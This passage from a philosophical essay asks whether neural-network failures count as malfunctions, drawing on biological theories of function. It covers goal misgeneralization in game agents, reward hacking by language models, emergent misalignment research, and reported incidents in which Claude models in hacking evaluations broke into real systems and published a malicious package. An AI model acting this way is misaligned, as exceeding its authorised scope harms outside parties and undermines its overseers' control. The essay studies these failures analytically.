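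Cosmides and Tooby also warn that a new environment can do real damage. Organisms develop from their genes and the regular features of their surroundings, so an unprecedented change in those surroundings can act like a mutation. Cosmides and Tooby expect modern humans to have scores of dysfunctions for this reason. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, separates mismatch from dysfunction using the water flea Daphnia, which can grow a protective helmet. In a pond without predators, the helmet is a mismatch. If the flea then dies of malnutrition, there is also a dysfunction, which the mismatch caused but did not logically imply.

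Lilienfeld and Marino (1999) argue in *Essentialism Revisited* that Wakefield's account of disorder cannot handle mismatches between evolutionary design and novel environments. Richters and Hinshaw (1999) argue in *The Abduction of Disorder in Psychiatry* that intact psychological processes can produce disorder when the social environment has changed enough. Garson raises the possibility that some anxiety disorders arise this way. If these critics are right, a disorder need not involve a dysfunction. But their objection depends on the distinction between dysfunction and mismatch, so it gives no reason to call a mismatched trait dysfunctional. It also suggests that a network's error can be serious and worth fixing without being a malfunction.

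Environments can also be internal. *A domino theory of disease* applies the idea of mismatch to conditions inside the body and calls the result somatic mismatch. Something similar would happen if a flipped digit ruined the first layer of AlexNet. The later layers would receive patterns unlike any in training and produce nonsense. Only the first layer would be malfunctioning, because the later layers would still be sound but in the wrong environment.

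### Four ways of going wrong

In *Biological Criteria of Disease*, Matthewson and Griffiths (2017) think that medicine distinguishes disease from health too simply. They argue that things can go wrong in biology in four ways, only one of which is a broken part. Veit (2021) sets out their examples in *Biological normativity*.

- A mechanism fails. Mice of one mutant strain have faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, and become obese.
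- The environment is not Normal in Millikan's sense. Male glow-worms cannot find mates near brightly lit houses, although their mate-finding mechanism is sound. Carbon monoxide poisoning is a human example.
- The environment is Normal but harsh. A monkey flower in poor soil flowers early and sets few seeds, which is the best it can do there.
- A reasonable bet turns out badly. People born in cold climates develop fewer sweat glands and suffer for it if they move somewhere hot.

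The first two kinds of failure are judged by past selection, and the other two by a forward-looking standard, how well the organism survives and leaves descendants. Schwartz objects that only the first kind involves something wrong *with* the organism, while in the others something has merely gone wrong *for* it. Veit replies that all four are respectable science because biologists talk in all four ways. This supports the wider scheme as an account of misfortune, but Schwartz's distinction still holds and is the one that matters for malfunction, since an organism can be in trouble when nothing is wrong with it, like a glow-worm under a street lamp.

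Off-distribution failure fits the second way best. The third and fourth help describe errors on ordinary inputs. A network might mislabel photographs taken at dusk more often even though its training set included plenty of them, or it might answer "camel" for a brown blur because most such blurs in its training set were camels. The forward-looking standard is hard to apply to networks, though. A network has no biological descendants, and its nearest equivalent to fitness is its loss, which stops affecting the weights once engineers freeze them.

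### The argument from changed environment

These distinctions support an argument that off-distribution failure is not malfunction.

1. An item malfunctions only if a defect of its own would hinder it from performing its function even under Normal conditions.
2. For a trained network, Normal conditions include those features of the training inputs that explain how its weights produced correct outputs.
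3. When an intact network fails off-distribution, at least one of those features is missing.
4. If someone restored the missing features, the same network would perform its function.
5. An intact network that fails off-distribution is therefore not malfunctioning.

The first premise gives the right results for emphysema, thalidomide and the corrupted copy, where the trouble persists when conditions return to Normal. The fourth premise is easy to check for the cow-and-camel network, which gives the right answer as soon as the cow is back in a meadow. The argument covers only intact networks, so a corrupted copy can still malfunction on a beach.

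The middle premises are less secure, because nobody has said in general which features of a training set are Normal conditions. The photographs of cows all showed grass, but they had countless other features in common. Perhaps they were also all taken before 2020 with one brand of camera. The third premise can therefore be false, because a photograph from 2026 would be off-distribution in its date, even though the date has nothing to do with how the network recognised cows.

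One remedy is to count a feature as a Normal condition if removing it makes the network fail. Engineers can test for this by pasting cows onto sand or altering the colours, as the researchers altered the solar panels. But if they look only at the failures, the third premise becomes true by definition. Any input that an intact network gets wrong will differ in some way from the inputs it gets right, and calling that difference a missing Normal condition only restates that the network failed. Millikan rejected this move when she refused to define normal conditions as those in which a thing works.

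Biologists also find it hard to decide whether an environment is new. Some researchers describe vegetarianism as new to our species because our ancestors all ate meat, while others could call it familiar because every human culture has food taboos. The cow on the beach is equally ambiguous, since the training set contained both cows and sand and only the combination is new. Cofnas would settle such cases by asking whether the change disrupts a trait's function. This is a reasonable definition of mismatch, but it doesn't help someone who needs to identify the Normal conditions independently.

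A better remedy is to look at what drove the adjustments in training. Cosmides and Tooby define the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the selection pressures and surroundings that spread the genes behind an adaptation. The equivalent for a network is the set of regularities in its training data that shaped its weights. Researchers can study these directly, which they cannot do for the Pleistocene. In the cow-and-camel network, using the link between grass and the label "cow" lowered the loss, so the link shaped the weights, and this was true before anyone tested the network on photos of cows on beaches. The second and third premises hold for this network. The argument is weaker for a large language model, because its training text covers almost every subject and nobody can yet list the regularities that shaped its weights.

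Another objection to such models is that some systems are supposed to cope with unfamiliar conditions, so it seems too generous to excuse their failures because their surroundings were new. Developers vary the training conditions to help these systems generalize, as in CoinRun, a video game whose levels a program generates at random.

The same issue arises in research on human intelligence. Several researchers think general intelligence is an adaptation for dealing with novelty. Their critics call this a contradiction, since selection can only adapt a species to conditions that recur. Cofnas shows that it need not be, because an environment can keep changing, generation after generation, in ways that disrupt existing traits. Novelty itself then recurs, even though no particular novelty does. In a population with that history, an unfamiliar situation could be among the Normal conditions for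 intelligence.

Training can have the same structure. If a network has been trained on a thousand kinds of terrain, and training has favoured weights that coped with each new one, then a new kind of terrain is not in itself a departure from Normal conditions. The third premise fails for that network, at least for terrains that vary in roughly the ways the earlier ones did. This reasoning does not extend to deep water if the network was trained only on dry ground, however varied.

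The generality objection means that a changed environment can't excuse the network's failure, but it doesn't follow that the network malfunctions. A general-purpose network that fails on its thousand-and-first terrain may be like the classifier that mislabels one blurry calf. Training favoured weights that coped with most terrains but never with all of them. To call the failure a malfunction, one would still need to find a defect in the network, such as a flipped digit, or show that it has lost an ability that it or its ancestors had.

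### Claude models outside their test environment

The same argument can be applied to a 2026 incident involving general-purpose systems. Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of its Claude language models with exercises in which they had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models worked as agents, issuing commands and reading the results for many hours without human involvement. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, four models broke into real systems that had no part in the exercise. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed.

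Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was close to Cofnas's third type of mismatch. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the attacks mostly to a false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model act as its developers intend. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) called the behaviour misaligned and faulted the models for biased reasoning, which means explaining away evidence that their surroundings are real, and for recklessness, which means being willing to cause harm to complete a task.

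There is a good case for attributing some model failures to a mismatch between the training environment and the current one. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this makes its models more likely to conclude that they are in one when they are unsure. That conclusion was correct in training. A model that still relied on it on the real internet would be like an insect that uses polarised light to find water and mistakes a solar panel for water.

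Anthropic's experiments complicate the comparison with the insect. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's written reasoning had clearly labelled its evidence as real at only 1% of steps. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about the long task stopped it from doing so, whereas an insect has no unused ability to recognise water more accurately.

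The investigators also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. Its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real more often, rising from about 11% to 88% of replays, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If misrepresentation fully explained the behavior, a more accurate representation should have changed what the model did. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Mythos 5 apparently needed to be nearly certain that the target was real before it would stop, which is what Anthropic means by recklessness.

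An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits the diagnosis of mismatch better, although it was mistaken about its permission rather than about whether the company it was attacking was real. When investigators interrupted its run with questions, it usually answered that the company was real and that it had authorisation. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. In this case, correcting the representation largely corrected the behaviour. Anthropic still faults the model for hardly ever checking whether it had permission.

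This kind of behaviour did not require the open connection either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate British government test in which the testers had enabled internet access on purpose, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

According to the September verdict, then, part of the cause was dispositions that the model already had by the end of training, which a diagnosis of mismatch leaves out. In an experiment that directly supports this, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that shared the first part of its training and then received more training in respecting boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the alternative version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and Mythos 5 about 4.1. The origin of the dispositions is less clear. Anthropic found milder examples of biased reasoning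 during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, so there is no good evidence that training directly favoured them.

None of this makes the behaviour a malfunction. Calling a model misaligned compares its behaviour with what its developers want, and a sound network can fall short of that in conditions its training did not prepare it for. Newer models behave better in the same situation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. But this improvement does not show that the older model malfunctioned. Similarly, dark moths did better than pale ones on sooty bark even though the pale moths' wings were not defective.

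## Goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Claude Mythos 5 still had its skills, whatever went wrong with it. Researchers have studied this kind of failure most closely in small agents that play simple video games, because they can control everything in those agents' training.

### Failing capably

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiments on goal misgeneralization. People had discussed the problem online since at least 2016, but Langosco and colleagues formally defined it and deliberately produced it in trained networks.

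Suppose engineers train an agent to maximize a reward R, then deploy it in an environment that differs from the training environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably but now earns little reward and appears to optimize a different reward, R′. R is the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by changing the contrast of the screen that a game-playing agent sees. Behaviour that earned high reward in training, such as driving in circles in the faulty racing game, is a different case, because the mistake lies in the reward itself.

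The word "appears" needs some discipline, since with enough ingenuity one can ascribe a goal to almost anything. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over the possible goals with prior weights η(R). In the same way, p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d from observations to actions. A policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt is on average greater than p_dev.

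Langosco and colleagues tested this method on paths they constructed in a small grid. When a path always led to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced it. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the probability was about 0.07. The method is hard to apply to anything much larger because the sums become intractable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never define how low a "low" reward has to be.

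### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

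The trained agents may not have ignored the coin completely, because they missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if it could not detect the coin and only ran into it by chance. However, a later replication found that agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at going for it in the new levels, and more randomization helped further. The obstacles and enemies had always varied from level to level, but that variation had only trained the agents to cope with them.

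The agents' behaviour fits the goal of going right, but they might instead have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it carried on through it. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the part that chooses the moves behaved as if the aim were to go right, while the critic scored situations as if the aim were to reach the wall, and neither aim matched the reward.

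In the first maze experiment, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Even when the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

In a second maze, which had no favoured location, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues say that this is goal misgeneralization if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. Nothing in the training reward favoured lines over yellow things, so only the designers' intention could make the gem the wrong choice.

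In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

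An agent can behave predictably when it meets a choice that its training never posed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. About 90% of the time, they could use an agent's other choices to predict which object in a new pair it would reach more often. Agents trained on two targets remained partly attracted to the first after training on the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour had mattered more in Langosco and colleagues' maze. The training reward evidently only partly determines what an agent will pursue, and the network's design and the order of its training also contribute.

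### Following a bad guide

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization* and gave the phenomenon that name. Langosco and colleagues had previously called it "objective robustness failure". Shah and colleagues also found an example in an agent that other researchers had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner.

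Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert around the obstacles and lost points at one sphere after another. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the points it had just lost. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near one spot and earned roughly nothing, which was still better than it did by competently following the anti-expert.

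Their definition covers any learning system, not only those trained by reward. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit a different goal instead. "Capable" means that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. The system need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

In one of their examples, they showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking the user for the two unknown values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it tended to ask what 6 was before answering. Every sample dialogue began with questions, so the samples were equally consistent with "always ask something first" and "ask for what you need".

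### How rare the revealing cases can be

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how often the intended goal and its rival must require different behaviour in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats this mathematically. It starts with two reward functions, one for the true goal and one for a proxy goal, such as reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than an amount C. Let α be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training and β the proportion in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

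Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average return over the training levels, but in practice it only gets close, say within ε of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy comes within ε of the maximum in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it falls more than βC short on the true goal. The training loss is easy to bound when returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not that training will find such a policy.

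The alternative they study is to minimize the worst regret. A policy's regret on a level is the gap between the best possible return there and the return it gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where π is the policy, θ the level, V the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks whichever levels give the policy the most regret, and training tries to keep even that regret low. A mouse that ignores the cheese therefore meets a great many levels with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the optimum on this objective is within ε of the best true return in deployment too. A perfect policy has no regret on any level, so a policy within ε of perfection has a regret of at most ε even on the adversary's choice, and deployment cannot be worse than that.

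This guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested real training methods in three grid worlds, with cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Ordinary training misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The most advanced one, which was given the best possible score for every level, succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero proportion tested. Methods without those scores have to estimate regret from the best score so far, and one such method did worse than ordinary training in the chest world.

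The 10% figure complicates the idea that these agents fail only because their surroundings are new. If 5% of training levels place the cheese outside the corner, for example, the mouse has met such levels many times and has lost reward by ignoring the cheese. This makes it harder to say that a Normal condition is missing, because the supposedly abnormal situation was a small part of training.

### A language model that always answers A

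Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that examples like these reveal much about more capable systems. Many of them involve very simple agents, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

But a model that can work out the right answer may still not choose it. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so the models were rewarded only for correct answers. They then shuffled the options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, when guessing would give 25%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models still did the arithmetic correctly in their written reasoning and then picked A. Qwen2.5-3B did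 this on about 66% of the test questions, as judged by another language model, though a stricter check that looked for the right final number put the figure at 19%.

Thorstad can point out that the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, and the experiment suggests that capability often helps. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that understanding a task is enough, because Qwen2.5-3B plainly understood many of the problems it got wrong.

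The example fits the definition of goal misgeneralization in most respects, because the reward was correct and the model kept its skill and behaved consistently. However, "choose A" is so simple that it looks more like one of Langosco and colleagues' fixed rules than a goal. The model's arithmetic also doesn't help it choose A, whereas the CoinRun agent uses its jumping to reach the end of the level.

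### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a model already trained to behave as a helpful assistant, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators and recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues called this strange generalization emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

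Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers had a similar effect. They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. When a model had become misaligned from training on insecure code, fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment.

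Later work has found the effect less uniform. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, and that stopping fine-tuning early usually prevented it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. In the broadest comparison, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565.

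This appears to fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, since the questions are unlike the fine-tuning data and the models usually remain fluent and coherent. Domingues and colleagues include in their definition of emergent misalignment that the change is not a loss of capability. In practice, misalignment and loss of capability can be hard to separate. The model with the highest score, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

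The intended objective is harder to identify in fine-tuning on insecure code than in CoinRun. CoinRun's reward was exactly what the designers wanted, and it is still defined when the coin moves. Fine-tuning on insecure code rewards something bad from the start, and its loss doesn't score answers about dictators. To apply the definition, one has to assume that the experimenters intended something like "write insecure code, and otherwise carry on as before". The training examples fit that goal, but they also fit "be harmful".

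It is also unclear whether the models pursue any single alternative goal. If they were aiming to be harmful, we would expect them to succeed more than 6% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a model gives more harmful answers the closer a question is to the fine-tuning data, as measured in the original model's representations. It found no general direction of misalignment that carries over from one fine-tuned model to another. This looks more like bad habits spreading to similar questions than like a new aim. Nadaf's results are evidence against this view. Removing a small set of "persona" directions from one model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut its misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, although it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Even if Nadaf is right, a persona is a broad manner of behaving and need not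 involve a particular goal. Emergent misalignment is therefore at best related to goal misgeneralization, and the maths models are a better example of goal misgeneralization in language models.

### What the surviving competence shows

Neander's test for malfunction asks whether an item is unable to do what selection favoured it for. By most versions of this test, the CoinRun agent does not malfunction. It can run, jump, dodge and reach distant parts of a level, and nothing in it has changed since training ended. Whether its function is to go right or to get the coin depends on what training selected for. The agent performs the first function very well. It isn't performing the second, but even if that is its function, no part of the agent is obviously broken.

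Shah and colleagues' definition nearly guarantees that a misgeneralizing system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, because a system that couldn't would count as a capability failure instead. But their standard of ability is generous. Conley's failing heart can also pump efficiently if given drugs or surgery, but that doesn't make it healthy. Similarly, an agent that needs more training before it will go for the coin is in one sense unable to go for it now. Goal misgeneralization is therefore not clearly a malfunction by the criterion of inability, but the criterion doesn't rule out that it is one.

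Competence alone doesn't settle whether a system is malfunctioning, either. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells find and thoroughly destroy the cells that make insulin. Doctors still say the immune system is malfunctioning, because a healthy one spares the body's own tissue. The CoinRun agent is different because no earlier version of it could tell a coin from the end of a level when the two were in different places. It more closely resembles a hand-reared jackdaw, which courts humans as skillfully as a normal jackdaw courts other jackdaws.

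By that standard, emergent misalignment is a better candidate for malfunction than CoinRun, although it fits the definition of goal misgeneralization less well. The model was fine-tuned from one that answered the same questions properly. New training changed its weights, as it did those of the cow classifier retrained on sheep and goats, but that training favoured the new weights because they produced insecure code, not because they praised dictators. If the wider misbehaviour is a by-product, it looks rather like damage from a drug taken for another condition.

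I would not press the comparison too far.

The model can still answer well, since 94% of its answers to the wider set of questions were not misaligned, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the change. It is more like a heart that pumps somewhat less well than it should than one that has stopped.

### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

Nate Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization" because the prefix "mis-" suggests that the system had the right idea and applied it wrongly, which he says is often false. Suppose that an AI seems during training to be trying to make people happy, and later does something terrible. It may have had a concept of happiness that matched ours in ordinary cases but differed in extreme ones. Or it may have been pursuing a mixture of other things that happened to produce the right behaviour in training. Soares finds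 the word misleading in both cases, but more so in the second.

He compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes, but their descendants invented condoms. The descendants were not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because no such concept guided them. On this view, an agent that learned only to go right has not misapplied the idea of getting the coin.

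Defenders of the word reply that it describes behaviour and implies nothing about concepts. A programmer whose software does Y when she wanted X will say it did the wrong thing, meaning wrong by her own plan. Shah and colleagues' definition supports this reading, since it requires no internal goal. Critics answer that the word still suggests the training data had one naturally correct generalization, which the system missed. That complaint is fair in the yellow gem case, where the data favoured neither the gem nor the red line.

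Whether a system lacks the intended concept is partly an empirical question. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking networks, trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five region at the top right. Some of the network's internal channels track where the cheese is, even though the network often heads for the corner instead, and in some mazes it does go to the cheese. The network therefore has at least some of the information that the intended goal requires, so it is too simple to say that it never had the concept. But the finding fits Soares's description of a mixture of goals that balanced in training and stopped balancing afterwards.

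If the defenders are right about what the word means, calling a failure misgeneralization, like calling a model misaligned, does not show that anything has malfunctioned.

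## What training selected for when two goals earn the same reward

To say whether the CoinRun agent has failed when it runs past the coin, we must first decide whether its function is to get the coin or to go right. The training record does not obviously help. In every training level the agent got the coin by going right, so a complete list of its moves and rewards would be the same under either description.

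Philosophers call this problem functional indeterminacy. They had debated it for decades, using frogs and bacteria as examples, before anyone trained an agent on CoinRun.

### Frogs, pellets and magnets

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. In a pond these are often flies, so the frog gets fed, but it will also snap at a pellet that someone flicks past. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the frog's detector is for finding flies, but not if it is for finding small, dark, moving things.

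Jerry Fodor made the problem harder by supposing that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that snapping at flies would then be exactly as adaptive as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we cannot tell from the history of selection which of them the detector is for. No real pond fits this assumption, but CoinRun's training levels come close, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

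Even without this assumption, selection favoured the frog's detector for a chain of effects. The detector responded to specks, which helped the frog to catch them, and so to feed itself and breed. The agent's outputs start a similar chain. They move a character to the right, the character touches the coin, the game gives a reward, and the training algorithm reinforces the weights responsible. Each link helps to explain why those weights persisted, so each is a candidate for their function.

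Fred Dretske's example of the marine bacteria has the same structure. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards towards the north in the northern hemisphere. By swimming north they reach deep mud with little oxygen, which suits them because oxygen poisons them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. (Real bacteria are less uniform than this. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes one from New England that swims south.)

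Dretske wanted an example of a mistake in nature that did not depend on anyone's opinion, but he was not sure he had found one. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, they have misrepresented where that water is, but if it is to indicate magnetic north, they have worked perfectly even though the bacterium dies.

Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of cues that it might be detecting instead. He later stopped treating learning as a general requirement, but it is still useful for thinking about networks. There would be more reason to call an agent a coin-seeker if it kept learning after deployment and came to find coins by their colour once the layout of the levels stopped helping. The CoinRun agent's weights were fixed by deployment, and it had only one reliable way of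 reaching coins.

### Neander's reading and Millikan's

Neander and Millikan both think that the frog's detector has a definite function, but they disagree about what it is. Neander identifies it by what causes the frog's internal signal. Selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that ancestral frogs had, and a frog's visual system responds to an object's size, darkness and movement, not to how nutritious it is. She concludes that the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly. Frogs can still make mistakes on this view, as when one with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

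Millikan starts from whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the frog this is the mechanism that launches the tongue, and its function is to provide food. She then asks what had to be true when the mechanism succeeded in feeding the frog's ancestors. There had to be food in front of them, so the signal means "frog food here", and it is false when a pellet sets it off.

Paul Pietroski invented a case as an objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here". But a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf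 to reach a red flag, and it might not recognise a snorf. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the state means "red". Millikan accepts the odd result, and points out that an animal's food can matter to it as nourishment even though nourishment is invisible.

Other philosophers doubt there is a single right answer. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the frog's case undecided, and Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food".

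### The CoinRun agent on each reading

The agent resembles a kimu, with "right" in place of red and the coin in place of safety from snorf. But both theories are about what signals mean, so they have to be adapted somewhat to apply to what an agent is supposed to do.

Neander's approach begins with the features of the screen that affected the agent's moves. Obstacles and enemies clearly did, but the coin had little effect, since agents scored almost the same when it was invisible. Training cannot have favoured weights for a sensitivity they lacked, so it favoured responding to the terrain with moves that carried the agent to the right. The agent still does this when someone moves the coin, so on this approach it performs its function.

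Millikan's approach starts with the layers that turn the network's internal signals into moves. Those layers persisted because their moves earned reward, which came only from reaching the coin. Moves to the right earned reward only when the coin was on the right, so a signal that steers the agent rightwards means roughly "the coin is that way", and the function of the moves is to reach the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the signal is false and the agent fails to perform its function. Like a healthy magnetotactic bacterium moved to the wrong hemisphere, though, the agent has no defect, and it will collect the coin again as soon as someone puts the coin back on the right.

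Dividing a network into producers and consumers of signals is somewhat artificial. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory doesn't use this division, but it assigns meanings in much the same way as Millikan's, so it would probably lead to the same conclusion here.

The agent does not malfunction on either reading. A critic might object that something whose function is to get coins should be able to find them, and that an agent that barely responds to coins is defective in the way a blind eye is. But earlier eyes could see, whereas no earlier version of this agent had to look for a coin. The objection works only if the agent's function is to get the coin *wherever it is*. Doing that would have earned the reward, but the selected-effects theory bases functions on what past items actually did.

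When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the two goals no longer always earned the same reward, and the agents learned to go for the coin much more often. But if training had stopped before they learned this, an agent's weights would still have persisted because they made it go right. Similarly, a dry climate favours plants with deep roots, but that does not mean the shallow roots of a plant that has survived so far have the function of reaching deep water.

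The agent can malfunction on either reading. If a flipped digit makes a copy of the agent run into the first wall and stay there, the copy neither moves right nor gets the coin, and we can call it broken without deciding between Neander and Millikan.

### Whether the coin breaks the tie

An obvious argument for preferring the coin is that the game rewarded the agent only for touching it, so the coin caused the reward and the direction was just correlated with it.

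Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* seems to fit this argument well. He explained it in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with one of his son's toys, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with round holes, large in the top disc and smaller in each one below. If a child shakes the toy with balls of different sizes at the top, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there has been selection *of* green balls, because they reached the bottom, but the selection was *for* smallness, because their size let them through and a small red ball would have fallen just as far.

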